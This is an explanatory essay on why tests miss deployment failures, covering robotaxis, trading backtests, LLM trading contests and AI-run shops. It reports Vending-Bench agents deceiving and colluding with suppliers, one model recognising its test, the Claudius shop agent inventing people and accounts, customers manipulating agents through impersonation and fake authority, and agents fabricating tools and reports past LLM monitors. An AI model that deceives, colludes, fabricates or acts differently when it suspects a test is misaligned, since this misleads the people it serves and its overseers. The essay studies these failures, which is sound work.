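Identical cars tend to fail together when they meet the same condition, which engineers call correlated failure. Five of the six freeway events in Phoenix happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. On 5 November, three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame. Human drivers also make mistakes at confusing roadworks, but they differ in eyesight, caution and experience, so one driver's mistake is a weaker guide to what the next will do.

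An average failure rate does not show this difference. Suppose two fleets of 4,000 taxis each average four stranded cars a day. In one fleet the cars fail independently, so the chance of 20 or more failures on the same day is about one in 100 million. In the other, no car fails for 999 days, and on the thousandth a blackout strands all 4,000 at once, which can paralyse a city.

Correlation also reduces how much a large fleet can reveal about its own reliability. If *N* cars operate on the same day and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them, they provide about as much evidence about the average failure rate as

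*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cars. With 4,000 cars and a correlation of only 0.01, the result is 98. For a condition that affects a whole city, the relevant exposure is closer to the number of times the condition has occurred than to the number of miles driven. Even 270 million miles may include only one blackout as large as San Francisco's.

Shared software makes repairs faster. In 12 days, Waymo changed how more than 3,000 cars behave around school buses, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could do. But a fault in an update will spread just as widely. Some conditions may also be too rare or too dangerous to learn about by waiting for them to occur. After the power cut, Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand "some sort of proof" that robotaxis will cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's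 *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could put out the traffic lights and cut the cars' connection to remote staff at the same time.

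## Trading algorithms: backtests against live results

Traders test a trading rule with a *backtest*, which calculates what the rule would have earned at past prices, much as Waymo's engineers replay recorded drives to find out what new software would have done. The rule might be to buy a share when its price rises above its average for the past 50 days and sell when it falls below. A program goes through ten years of daily prices, simulates each trade the rule requires, subtracts the fees and reports the profit. This takes seconds and risks no money, so a trader can try thousands of rules before using one.

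The usual summary of a backtest is the *Sharpe ratio*:

(average return − risk-free rate) / volatility

The risk-free rate is what short-term government debt pays, and volatility is the standard deviation of the returns. A rule that earns 10 per cent a year with a volatility of 12 per cent, while government debt pays 4 per cent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Return alone is a poor summary because a trader can roughly double the expected gain by borrowing to double the size of each bet. That also doubles the volatility, so the ratio stays about the same.

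### 888 algorithms on Quantopian

Quantopian was a website where the public could write trading algorithms and backtest them on American share prices. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with their results on at least six months of later prices. Users could not have fitted their algorithms to those prices, which did not exist yet.

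The Sharpe ratio from the backtest barely predicted later performance, explaining less than 2.5 per cent of the variation (a correlation below 0.16). Volatility and maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak to a later low, were better predictors. Knowing whether an algorithm hedged, meaning that it balanced its bets to depend less on the whole market rising, also helped. A machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtest explained 17 per cent of the variation.

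The backtests predicted later results weakly partly because of luck in the later period. Over *T* years, the random error in a measured Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 1/√*T*, or 1.4 for six months, which is a variance of 2. If the algorithms' true ratios have a standard deviation of 1, someone who knew every true ratio exactly could explain only 1/(1 + 2), or a third, of the variation in six months of results, and the backtests explained far less than a third.

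Wiecki and colleagues also found a larger gap between backtest and later performance when an algorithm's developer had run more backtests. People may run more backtests on complicated ideas, so the extra testing may not have caused the whole gap. But it would cause some of it, because choosing the best of many backtests favors versions that did well partly by chance.

### The best of 100 worthless rules

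Suppose a trader tries 100 rules, none of which has any merit, so that each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. In a one-year backtest, each rule's measured ratio is pure random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single rule has a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring above 2, which most investors would consider excellent. If the rules are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

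1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

or 90 per cent. The average score of the best rule depends on how many the trader tries and how many years of prices the backtest covers.

| Worthless rules tried | Average best Sharpe ratio, one-year backtest | Average best Sharpe ratio, five-year backtest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Suppose a trader backtests 100 rules that have no predictive power, discards 99, and shows an investor the one with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5. That rule's expected Sharpe ratio for the following year is zero, even if the market behaves exactly as before.

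*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that high simulated performance is easy to reach after trying relatively few variants of a strategy. Analysts rarely report how many variants they tried, so an investor who sees only the best one cannot correct for the selection. The same problem would affect the rule of three if a laboratory tested 100 versions of a robot and reported only the one with no failures.

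Longer backtests reduce the problem slowly. Even with about 25 years of prices, the best of 100 worthless rules still scores 0.5 on average, and markets may have changed a great deal over that time.

### Changing markets and other traders

A trading rule that really worked can stop working. Markets change for unrelated reasons, such as a rise in interest rates or a change in an exchange's fees. Other traders may also respond to the strategy. If a share reliably rises the day after a certain kind of announcement, traders who notice will buy it sooner, and the next-day rise will shrink.

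Lucky selection (choosing a rule that did well in the backtest by chance) and changing markets would spoil a rule's results even if nobody ever traded on it, so only the response of other traders results from deployment. Tests miss lucky selection because they give too little exposure for the number of rules tried, and they miss market changes because test conditions differ from those in use.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tried to separate these effects. They examined 97 company characteristics that academic papers had found to predict share returns, and compared the returns associated with each in three periods: the years the original researchers had studied, the time between then and publication, and the years after publication. Compared with the first period, returns were 26 per cent lower in the second and 58 per cent lower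 in the third.

"Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examines 97 published patterns for predicting stock returns. Compared with the periods originally studied, average returns from these patterns were 26% lower between the end of the study period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treated the first fall as an upper limit on the effect of lucky selection, since readers could not yet have learned of the pattern from a journal. They attributed the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research. Consistent with this, returns held up better in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where it costs more to exploit a pattern.

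Publication is a weaker explanation for the fall in returns than it looks, because patterns that computers found by searching through data, without any help from journals, have faded about as much. Both kinds kept roughly half their original returns after the period in which researchers found them. Other traders may still be responsible, since investors could have discovered the unpublished patterns themselves, but the comparison makes it hard to blame journal readers in particular.

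*Why and how systematic strategies decay* also points to lucky selection. A pattern's year of publication alone explained 30 per cent of the variation in how much its Sharpe ratio fell, and the fall grew by five percentage points for each later year. Both explanations fit that trend, since later researchers had tried more patterns and later investors had more money to exploit them. Most of the other important predictors, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the pattern, related directly to overfitting.

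Paper trading, which means checking a rule on new prices without placing orders, exposes rules that were selected by luck and, if it goes on long enough, changes in the market. It cannot show how other people will react to real orders, and the same limit applies to tests of an LLM agent that sells to people who try to exploit it. Paper trading also cannot show how far real orders will move prices. The Quantopian comparison used simulated trades throughout, so the algorithms' own orders cannot explain the poor later results.

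### Knight Capital's old code

A backtest also leaves out the software that sends the orders. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost over $460 million because that software went wrong for 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

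Knight's router split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had switched on Power Peg.

| Date | Event |
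|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the share counter elsewhere in the program and does not retest Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs the new code in stages and misses one of eight servers |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | A Knight system emails staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled" |
| 1 August, 9:30 a.m. | The market opens |

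The flag started the new code on seven servers, where it worked, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

Staff received 97 of the emails before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and people generally did not read them. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing stopped orders when the account exceeded it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that displayed no limits and gave no automatic warnings.

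Knight Capital tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but this caused Power Peg to start running on those servers too.

This was a Bohrbug, because an order with the flag set would start the old code on the eighth server every time. A laboratory test of the new code could not have found it, since the laboratory machine would have had the new code installed. Releasing the code in stages did not expose it either, because the exchange programme that used the flag did not start until 1 August. But the SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the failure, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter.

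Knight had received a different kind of warning in October 2011. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery, one trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders. In 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges over the later failure. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

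### Language models as traders

LLM agents are even harder to backtest. A model trained on text from 2023 may have read how Tesla's shares performed in 2022, so a backtest on 2022 prices partly tests its memory. The model can also make different trades when run twice on the same data.

Early tests of LLM traders were also short. TradingAgents, a well-known system, was tested on three stocks for three months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced FINSABER, a backtesting system with data from 2000 to 2024, to see whether such results would last. The data include companies that later failed or left the stock exchange. Testing only on the survivors makes a strategy look better.

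The developers of a trading agent called FinMem reported a gain of 62 per cent on Tesla shares in a six-month test. When researchers repeated the test, FinMem gained 20 per cent with one model and 5 per cent with another. Both results were still much better than holding the shares, which lost 20 per cent. On Microsoft, both versions did worse than holding the shares.

The advantage disappeared in tests covering 2004 to 2024 and many more companies. The table gives average Sharpe ratios for two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, and for simply buying and holding shares.

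| Test | Buy and hold | FinAgent | FinMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five randomly chosen stocks at a time | 0.32 | 0.09 | −0.25 |
| Years when the S&P 500 index rose at least 20% | 0.61 | 0.12 | −0.19 |
| Years when it fell at least 20% | −0.28 | −0.38 | −0.97 |

Li, Kim and colleagues concluded that both agents were too cautious in rising markets and too bold in falling ones. The index fell that far in very few of these years, so the last row rests on little evidence. FinMem also traded far too often, and it lost five to nine times as large a share of its money to commissions as FinAgent did. The agents did badly even though their models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. FINSABER's tests are still backtests, and they cover two agents running on models that are now old.

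Live tests avoid the memory problem because nobody knows the prices in advance. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) gave 21 language models current prices and news for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The models managed simulated portfolios of 15 American stocks and separate portfolios on Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens.

All 21 models made money in stocks, with gains between 1.8 and 6.3 per cent. These gains probably reflect a rising market more than skill, as the S&P 500 rose about 5 per cent over the same weeks. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money. OpenAI's o3 had the second-highest return in stocks but lost 55 per cent on Polymarket, so success in one market did not predict success in the other.

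Yu and colleagues also compared the models' returns with their scores on LMArena, a benchmark in which people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The rank correlation was 0.05 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. With 21 models, even −0.38 could easily be chance, and neither correlation is evidence that models with higher LMArena scores earn higher returns.

To test whether the agents were guessing, the researchers recalculated returns using portfolios that were several days out of date. On Polymarket, the delay lowered returns by about 2 per cent. In stocks, a two-day delay raised returns very slightly. This suggests that the agents made some use of current information on Polymarket, but there is little evidence that they did so in stocks.

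Alpha Arena, a contest run by the American AI laboratory Nof1, used real money. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 asks whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. In the first season, six models each received $10,000 and the same instructions, and traded cryptocurrency futures for 17 days. They could borrow to make bets up to 20 times their money.

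Two of the six models made a profit, Qwen3-Max with 22 per cent and DeepSeek with 5 per cent. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63 per cent, but the final balance in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* implies a loss of 59 per cent.

In a follow-up, Season 1.5, eight models each traded tokens that track American technology stocks under four sets of rules, with $10,000 for each set. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that only six of the 32 accounts made money and that all 32 together lost about a third of their value.

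| Test | Period | Money | Profitable accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench, stocks | 18 August–24 October 2025 | Simulated | 21 of 21 |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | 18 August–24 October 2025 | Simulated | 4 of 21 |
| Alpha Arena, Season 1 | 18 October–early November 2025 | $60,000 | 2 of 6 |
| Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 | 20 November–early December 2025 | $320,000 | 6 of 32 |

Models have also done poorly in contests other than Nof1's. Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests and found that the median model made a profit in only two, according to Sina. Season 2 of Alpha Arena had not begun by late November 2026. Another live benchmark, Agent Market Arena, had run for two months without interruption when *When Agents Trade* (2025) described it. The benchmark pairs several agent designs with several language models, which should help researchers tell whether a loss comes from the model or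 from the software around it.

### How long a trading record has to be

GPT-4.1 had the best annual Sharpe ratio of the 21 stock-trading agents in LiveTradeBench, 2.64 over fifty trading days. That period is about a fifth of a year, so the random error in the ratio is about 1/√0.2, or 2.2, which is only slightly less than GPT-4.1's score. If 21 agents with no skill traded independently, the best of them would score about 4.2 on average. The real agents chose from the same 15 stocks and so shared much of their luck, which makes an outstanding score less likely, but 2.64 is still weak evidence of skill.

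Convincing evidence would take years to collect. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 must trade for four years before its measured ratio is, on average, two standard errors above zero, and an agent with a true ratio of 0.5 must trade for sixteen. Developers replace their models much faster than that, so hardly anyone would still be using the model by the time an LLM agent built on it had a long enough record of profits.

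The number of accounts does not make up for the short trading period, because accounts that trade in the same market tend to gain and lose together. When share prices fell sharply on 10 October 2025, all 21 agents in LiveTradeBench lost money, and most then moved more of their portfolios into cash. They therefore provided much less independent evidence than 21 unrelated agents would have.

Short records are much better evidence of trading habits than of profitability, because every order shows how the system trades. In Alpha Arena's first season, Qwen3-Max made 43 trades and Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238. Frequent trading is expensive even when the predictions are right. If each trade is worth $20,000 and the fee is 0.05 per cent, 238 trades cost $2,380, almost a quarter of a $10,000 account.

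These habits may not last. In one part of Season 1.5, Qwen made 1,418 trades, while the most successful model, Grok 4.20, made 158. The market, the rules and the instructions had all changed since the first season, so it is impossible to tell from the contest which change mattered. According to Sina, Nof1 found that small changes in the wording of the instructions could greatly alter how often a model traded, how much it risked and whether it bet on rising or falling prices. A model's behavior over a few weeks with one set of instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how it would trade with another.

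The small accounts also limit what can be learned from the contests about deployment. An agent with $10,000 barely affects a large market, and few professional traders would bother to study it. An agent with a billion dollars would move prices against itself and give other traders a reason to predict its orders. Knight's router, for example, accounted for more than half of all trading in 37 stocks during those 45 minutes, and their prices moved by more than 10 per cent.

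## A language model running an office shop

Other people have little reason to study an agent that trades with $10,000, but every customer of a shop run by an agent can save money by learning how to talk the agent into a discount. In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic had one of its Claude language models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Its partner was Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems and had already built a simulation of much the same job. The simulation serves as a pre-release test that can be compared with the shop's operating record.

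### How Vending-Bench works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders goods by email and directs a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about what they sell. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's money plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

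Each of these jobs is simple. The benchmark measures whether an agent can keep doing them sensibly for months of simulated time, an ability Backlund and Petersson call long-term coherence. The agent's input includes only the last 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of its history, so it has to keep notes on anything it will need for longer.

The customers are a formula. For each product, a language model chooses a usual price, the number sold per day at that price, and an elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to a change in price. Expected daily sales are then roughly

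base sales × (1 − elasticity × (price − usual price) / usual price)

with adjustments for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of goods in the machine. If a drink sells ten cans a day at $2 and its elasticity is 1.5, raising the price to $2.40 cuts sales to seven. Simulated customers can buy less, but they cannot ask for a discount, pretend to be someone else or tell a colleague which trick worked.

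### Runs that fell apart

Each model had five runs in early 2025. For comparison, one person did the job for five hours with the same tools and no preparation.

| Who ran the machine | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The runs ended in different ways, which the averages do not show. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, an email gave an order's expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent told its helper to stock the goods, which had not arrived, and the helper reported an error. The agent then wrote to a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

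Other models also misread deliveries but failed in different ways afterward. For about 1,300 messages, o3-mini typed out the names of its tools instead of using them. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action, first giving 30 days' notice and eventually one second. In most of these cases, the agent could have recovered by checking the stock again later in the day.

Sales tended to stop late in a run, but Backlund and Petersson doubt that this happened because the agents ran out of memory. This is partly because they found a correlation of only 0.17, across nine models, between the day an agent's memory filled and the day its sales stopped. That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and without that model the correlation rises to 0.81. Better evidence is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory had filled, and that GPT-4o mini did worse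 with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

### The scores of 2026

Those models are now old, and Andon Labs has replaced the benchmark with *Vending-Bench 2*, which runs for a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. In the simulation, suppliers may overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries may come late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs added these problems after having similar ones with its real machines. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of supermarkets and online stores that other developers have since built.

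Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages for September 2026:

| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the earlier collapse, but they still earn much less than they could. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result. That estimate is a calculation, not a score achieved by a person.

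A bank balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. All three models that Andon Labs added in September deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In an earlier contest between agents with neighbouring machines, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Under the benchmark's instructions, only the agent's final balance counts, which may encourage such conduct. It is not known whether the same models would cheat a real wholesaler.

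In November Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th, and it had recognised the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recalled from the published paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as staged and customers' complaints as test questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its suspicion may not have caused this caution, but if it did, the low score is poor evidence of how the model would run a shop it believed was real.

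### Project Vend, phase one

The real shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in the spring of 2025, under the nickname Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and talked on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

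Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful goods, but it lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and the shop's value fell most steeply when it bought a large batch that it would sell at a loss. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

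Discounts were the most persistent problem. Claudius handed out discount codes to people who asked and gave some items away. One employee questioned offering a 25 per cent staff discount when nearly every customer was staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too ready to grant requests.

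On 31 March Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, and later claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting, also invented, at which security told it that the episode was an April Fool's joke, and it went back to work.

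Anthropic could not explain what started the episode or how Claudius recovered. The set-up may have contributed, since it included some false information, such as that Claudius was using email when its messages went through Slack. One episode in a month at one shop is far too little data to estimate how often such episodes occur.

### Phase two

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the new tools, which let Claudius keep records of customers and orders, see what it had paid for each item, compare prices with a web browser, set reminders and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions were to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. A separate agent, Clothius, handled custom clothing and other branded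 goods.

The losses shrank, and from October 2025 the shops made a profit every week, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, which takes its figures from Anthropic's charts. Branded stress balls earned a margin of more than 40 per cent, but branded hats sold at a 50 per cent loss. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the required checks.

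It gave a less favourable account of Claudius's new manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved more than 800 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer, about eight times as many as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price of an item instead of part of it. Anyone counting only discounts would have judged the manager a success. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, so the two tended to make the same mistakes.

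Sometimes the two agents messaged each other all night. In one exchange, after nearly 13 hours, they were congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence" over sales of $527. Anthropic's testers had already seen a similar drift, which the company described in the document it published with the Claude 4 models. In the shop, it took up hours when the agents were supposed to be working, and staff found out in the morning. Firmer instructions eventually stopped it.

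The agents also made offers that conflicted with the law. One engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and offered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the later market price. A 1958 American law bans such contracts for onions, and the agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them so. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

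The false election began as a vote on what to call the manager. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the company had voted for that name, then asked to change it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in to reinstate Cash.

### The newsroom trial

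By late 2025 Anthropic's employees were used to the shop and were trying fewer tricks on it, so Anthropic installed Claudius in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom and invited the reporters to test the set-ups from both phases. The reporters talked Claudius into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The reporters tried both set-ups, so the bankruptcy is not evidence about the newer one alone. It still casts doubt on the simplest explanation for the office shop's profits, that the agent had learned to resist its customers. Anthropic acknowledged that it helped when employees tired of pressing Claudius for deals. A failure rate can fall because the agent improves or because customers push less hard, and in the office the agent and its customers were both changing at once.

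### What the simulation showed and what took real customers

The table sets the original Vending-Bench beside the real shops of 2025.

| Failure | In the simulation | In the real shops | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading a delivery date, then giving up | Common | Not reported | Best models work steadily for a simulated year |
| Language that grows ever more extreme | Threats to suppliers, report to the FBI | All-night messages between agents | Firmer instructions helped |
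| Selling below cost | Not reported | Metal cubes, hats | Rarer once the agent could see and check costs |
| Discounts for anyone who asked | No customer could ask | Constant | Fewer, but customers also asked less |
| Accepting false claims of authority | No customer could make any | False election | Still happening in phase two |

The simulation predicted one kind of failure quite well, in which an agent gets a fact about its situation wrong and then makes things worse at every step. The day Claudius claimed to be a man in a blazer resembles the simulated agent's report to the FBI in this way. The most expensive failures, such as the discounts, required customers who could talk to the agent. More runs of the original benchmark would never have produced them, because it calculated sales with a formula and had no customers who could ask for a discount.

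Whether an agent invented things to please a customer also depended on what it was asked. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had more than 500 users, and their agents were built on six language models. One agent, running on GPT-5, told an Andon Labs founder that it filled shopping carts on Amazon with an internal script. The script did not exist, but when questioned, the agent gave a name for it and listed its inputs. Another agent invented a pricing team with four named members.

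Andon Labs used other language models to monitor the agents' messages for misconduct. These monitors read short stretches of conversation, so they often could not distinguish true statements from false ones. A confident description of a tool looks the same whether or not the tool exists. The error would have gone unnoticed without someone who knew the answer.

### Customers who learn what works

Andon Labs reports that people tried to fool its agents several times a day at most of its sites. Even two attempts per machine per day would add up to more than 400 a month across seven machines. Successful tricks built on one another. At one site, a customer persuaded the agent to begin its messages with scores for each customer's "trust" and "business", and the agent began to give these scores more weight than profit. During a "happy hour" when it was selling everything for $1, it agreed to sell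 $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay with the credit he was buying. The agent also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. It cancelled happy-hour orders only after a customer asked whether the offer was viable and it asked Andon Labs for advice.

Elsewhere, people noticed that the agent saw only the display names of Slack users. They made a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and got the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The sales did not go through because a person had to approve every purchase. Andon Labs admits that more foresight could have prevented this, and a test with two users of the same name would have quickly exposed the fault. But someone has to think of that test, and people seeking cheap laptops had the most reason to.

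Learning of this kind changes the operational profile. Suppose one in 200 ways of asking for a free item works. A tester who tries 100 of them at random has about a 40 per cent chance of finding one that works, and might reasonably estimate the failure rate at half a per cent or less. Customers keep trying until something works, which takes 200 attempts on average, and then tell each other on Slack. If half of all later requests copy the successful one, the failure rate rises to about 50 per cent, a hundred times the tester's estimate, even though the agent and its faults are the same.

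Such customers exist only because the agent is deployed. They need something to gain, time to experiment and a way to share results, which a test written beforehand can only imitate. Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers, but the opponents it imitates are mostly ones Andon Labs had already met. However, an ordinary office would probably produce fewer attacks, since employees of AI companies enjoy breaking AI systems and reporters had been invited to do so. Andon Labs concedes that it gave up some realism to get so much free testing.

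### Andon Labs' businesses in 2026

All the shop failures so far involved models from 2025. In June 2026 Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". He said that after a year, he doubted humans could do much better. He was describing his own company's work, and the machine had the advantage that customers walked past it every day.

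Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. In Stockholm, it signed the lease for a café and put an agent called Mona in charge of the budget and operations, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The article appeared when the café had been open for only a couple of weeks, which is too early to learn much.

An agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. In August it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written the shop's rules on lateness itself, but people had to remind it of them. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) says that agents still have difficulty acting when nobody prompts them. An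 employee's late arrival doesn't prompt the agent the way a customer's request for a discount does. According to Slashdot, by September the shop had hardly any customers and was losing money fast, though Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, found its staff contented.

An agent in Vending-Bench is unlikely to fail for lack of customers. The simulation's formula gives every product a base level of sales, so an agent that stocks ordinary goods at ordinary prices will always sell some. Agents that start real businesses have no such guarantee. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began in late 2026, agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and try to make them profitable. The 15 businesses listed in early December, including a printer of funeral programmes and a translation service, had made 12 sales in total. Ten had sold nothing,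 and all 15 were losing money, with combined losses of $2,742. New businesses often lose money in their first weeks, so these may yet recover.

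## Eight weeks of failures in a personal-assistant agent

An agent that works alone on a schedule, unlike one that runs a shop, has no customers to complain when something goes wrong, so it can fail for weeks before anyone notices. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes such failures in a personal assistant that went into continuous use in March 2026. One person develops and operates the assistant with help from Claude. It is built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory, messaging and a scheduler.

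The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, including an evening digest and a weekly review, and uses models from eight providers. It has 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 governance checks, which compare the system with written rules. Over eight weeks the operator documented 22 incidents and published a full postmortem of each. All 22 involved silent failures, and the tests and checks reported no problem during most of them.

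### Five kinds of silent failure

The operator sorted the incidents by how they happened. Some began with a quirk of the platform. One such quirk stopped the watchdog, a program that checks whether other programs are working, and it stayed down for seven days because nothing was checking it.

Other failures came from wrong assumptions in the design. One program identified the parts of a model's answer by their position. When the model left out a line, every later part moved up one place, and messages arrived with a separator where the title should have been. Tests can share such assumptions. In a later incident, 12 tests passed because they contained a heading format that never occurred in real use.

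Sometimes the software detected an error but lost the explanation. The evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "502: Bad Gateway" because daytime jobs had used up the backup model provider's free quota. The provider's reply included this information, but each of the three programs that relayed it left some out, and the final alert gave the operator nothing to act on.

The largest class had eight incidents, most of them caused by operational steps that nobody had carried out. In one, the operator wrote, tested and installed a new daily analysis job but forgot to add it to the scheduler. Because the job never started, it wrote no error log, and three small bugs in the checking tools hid the omission.

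In the remaining class, fabrication, the system turned an error into a believable report.

### How an encoding error became a platform crisis

The clearest example involved a nightly job that looks for themes in about 290 notes.

1. A note copied from the web contained a malformed character. The program failed while writing its request to a language model and sent only part of it.
2. The software that handles such requests rejected the fragment with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
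3. The job printed that message on the same output channel as its results, and the next script saved everything on the channel as findings.
4. A second request asked a model to find themes in the findings, which were now full of error messages. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
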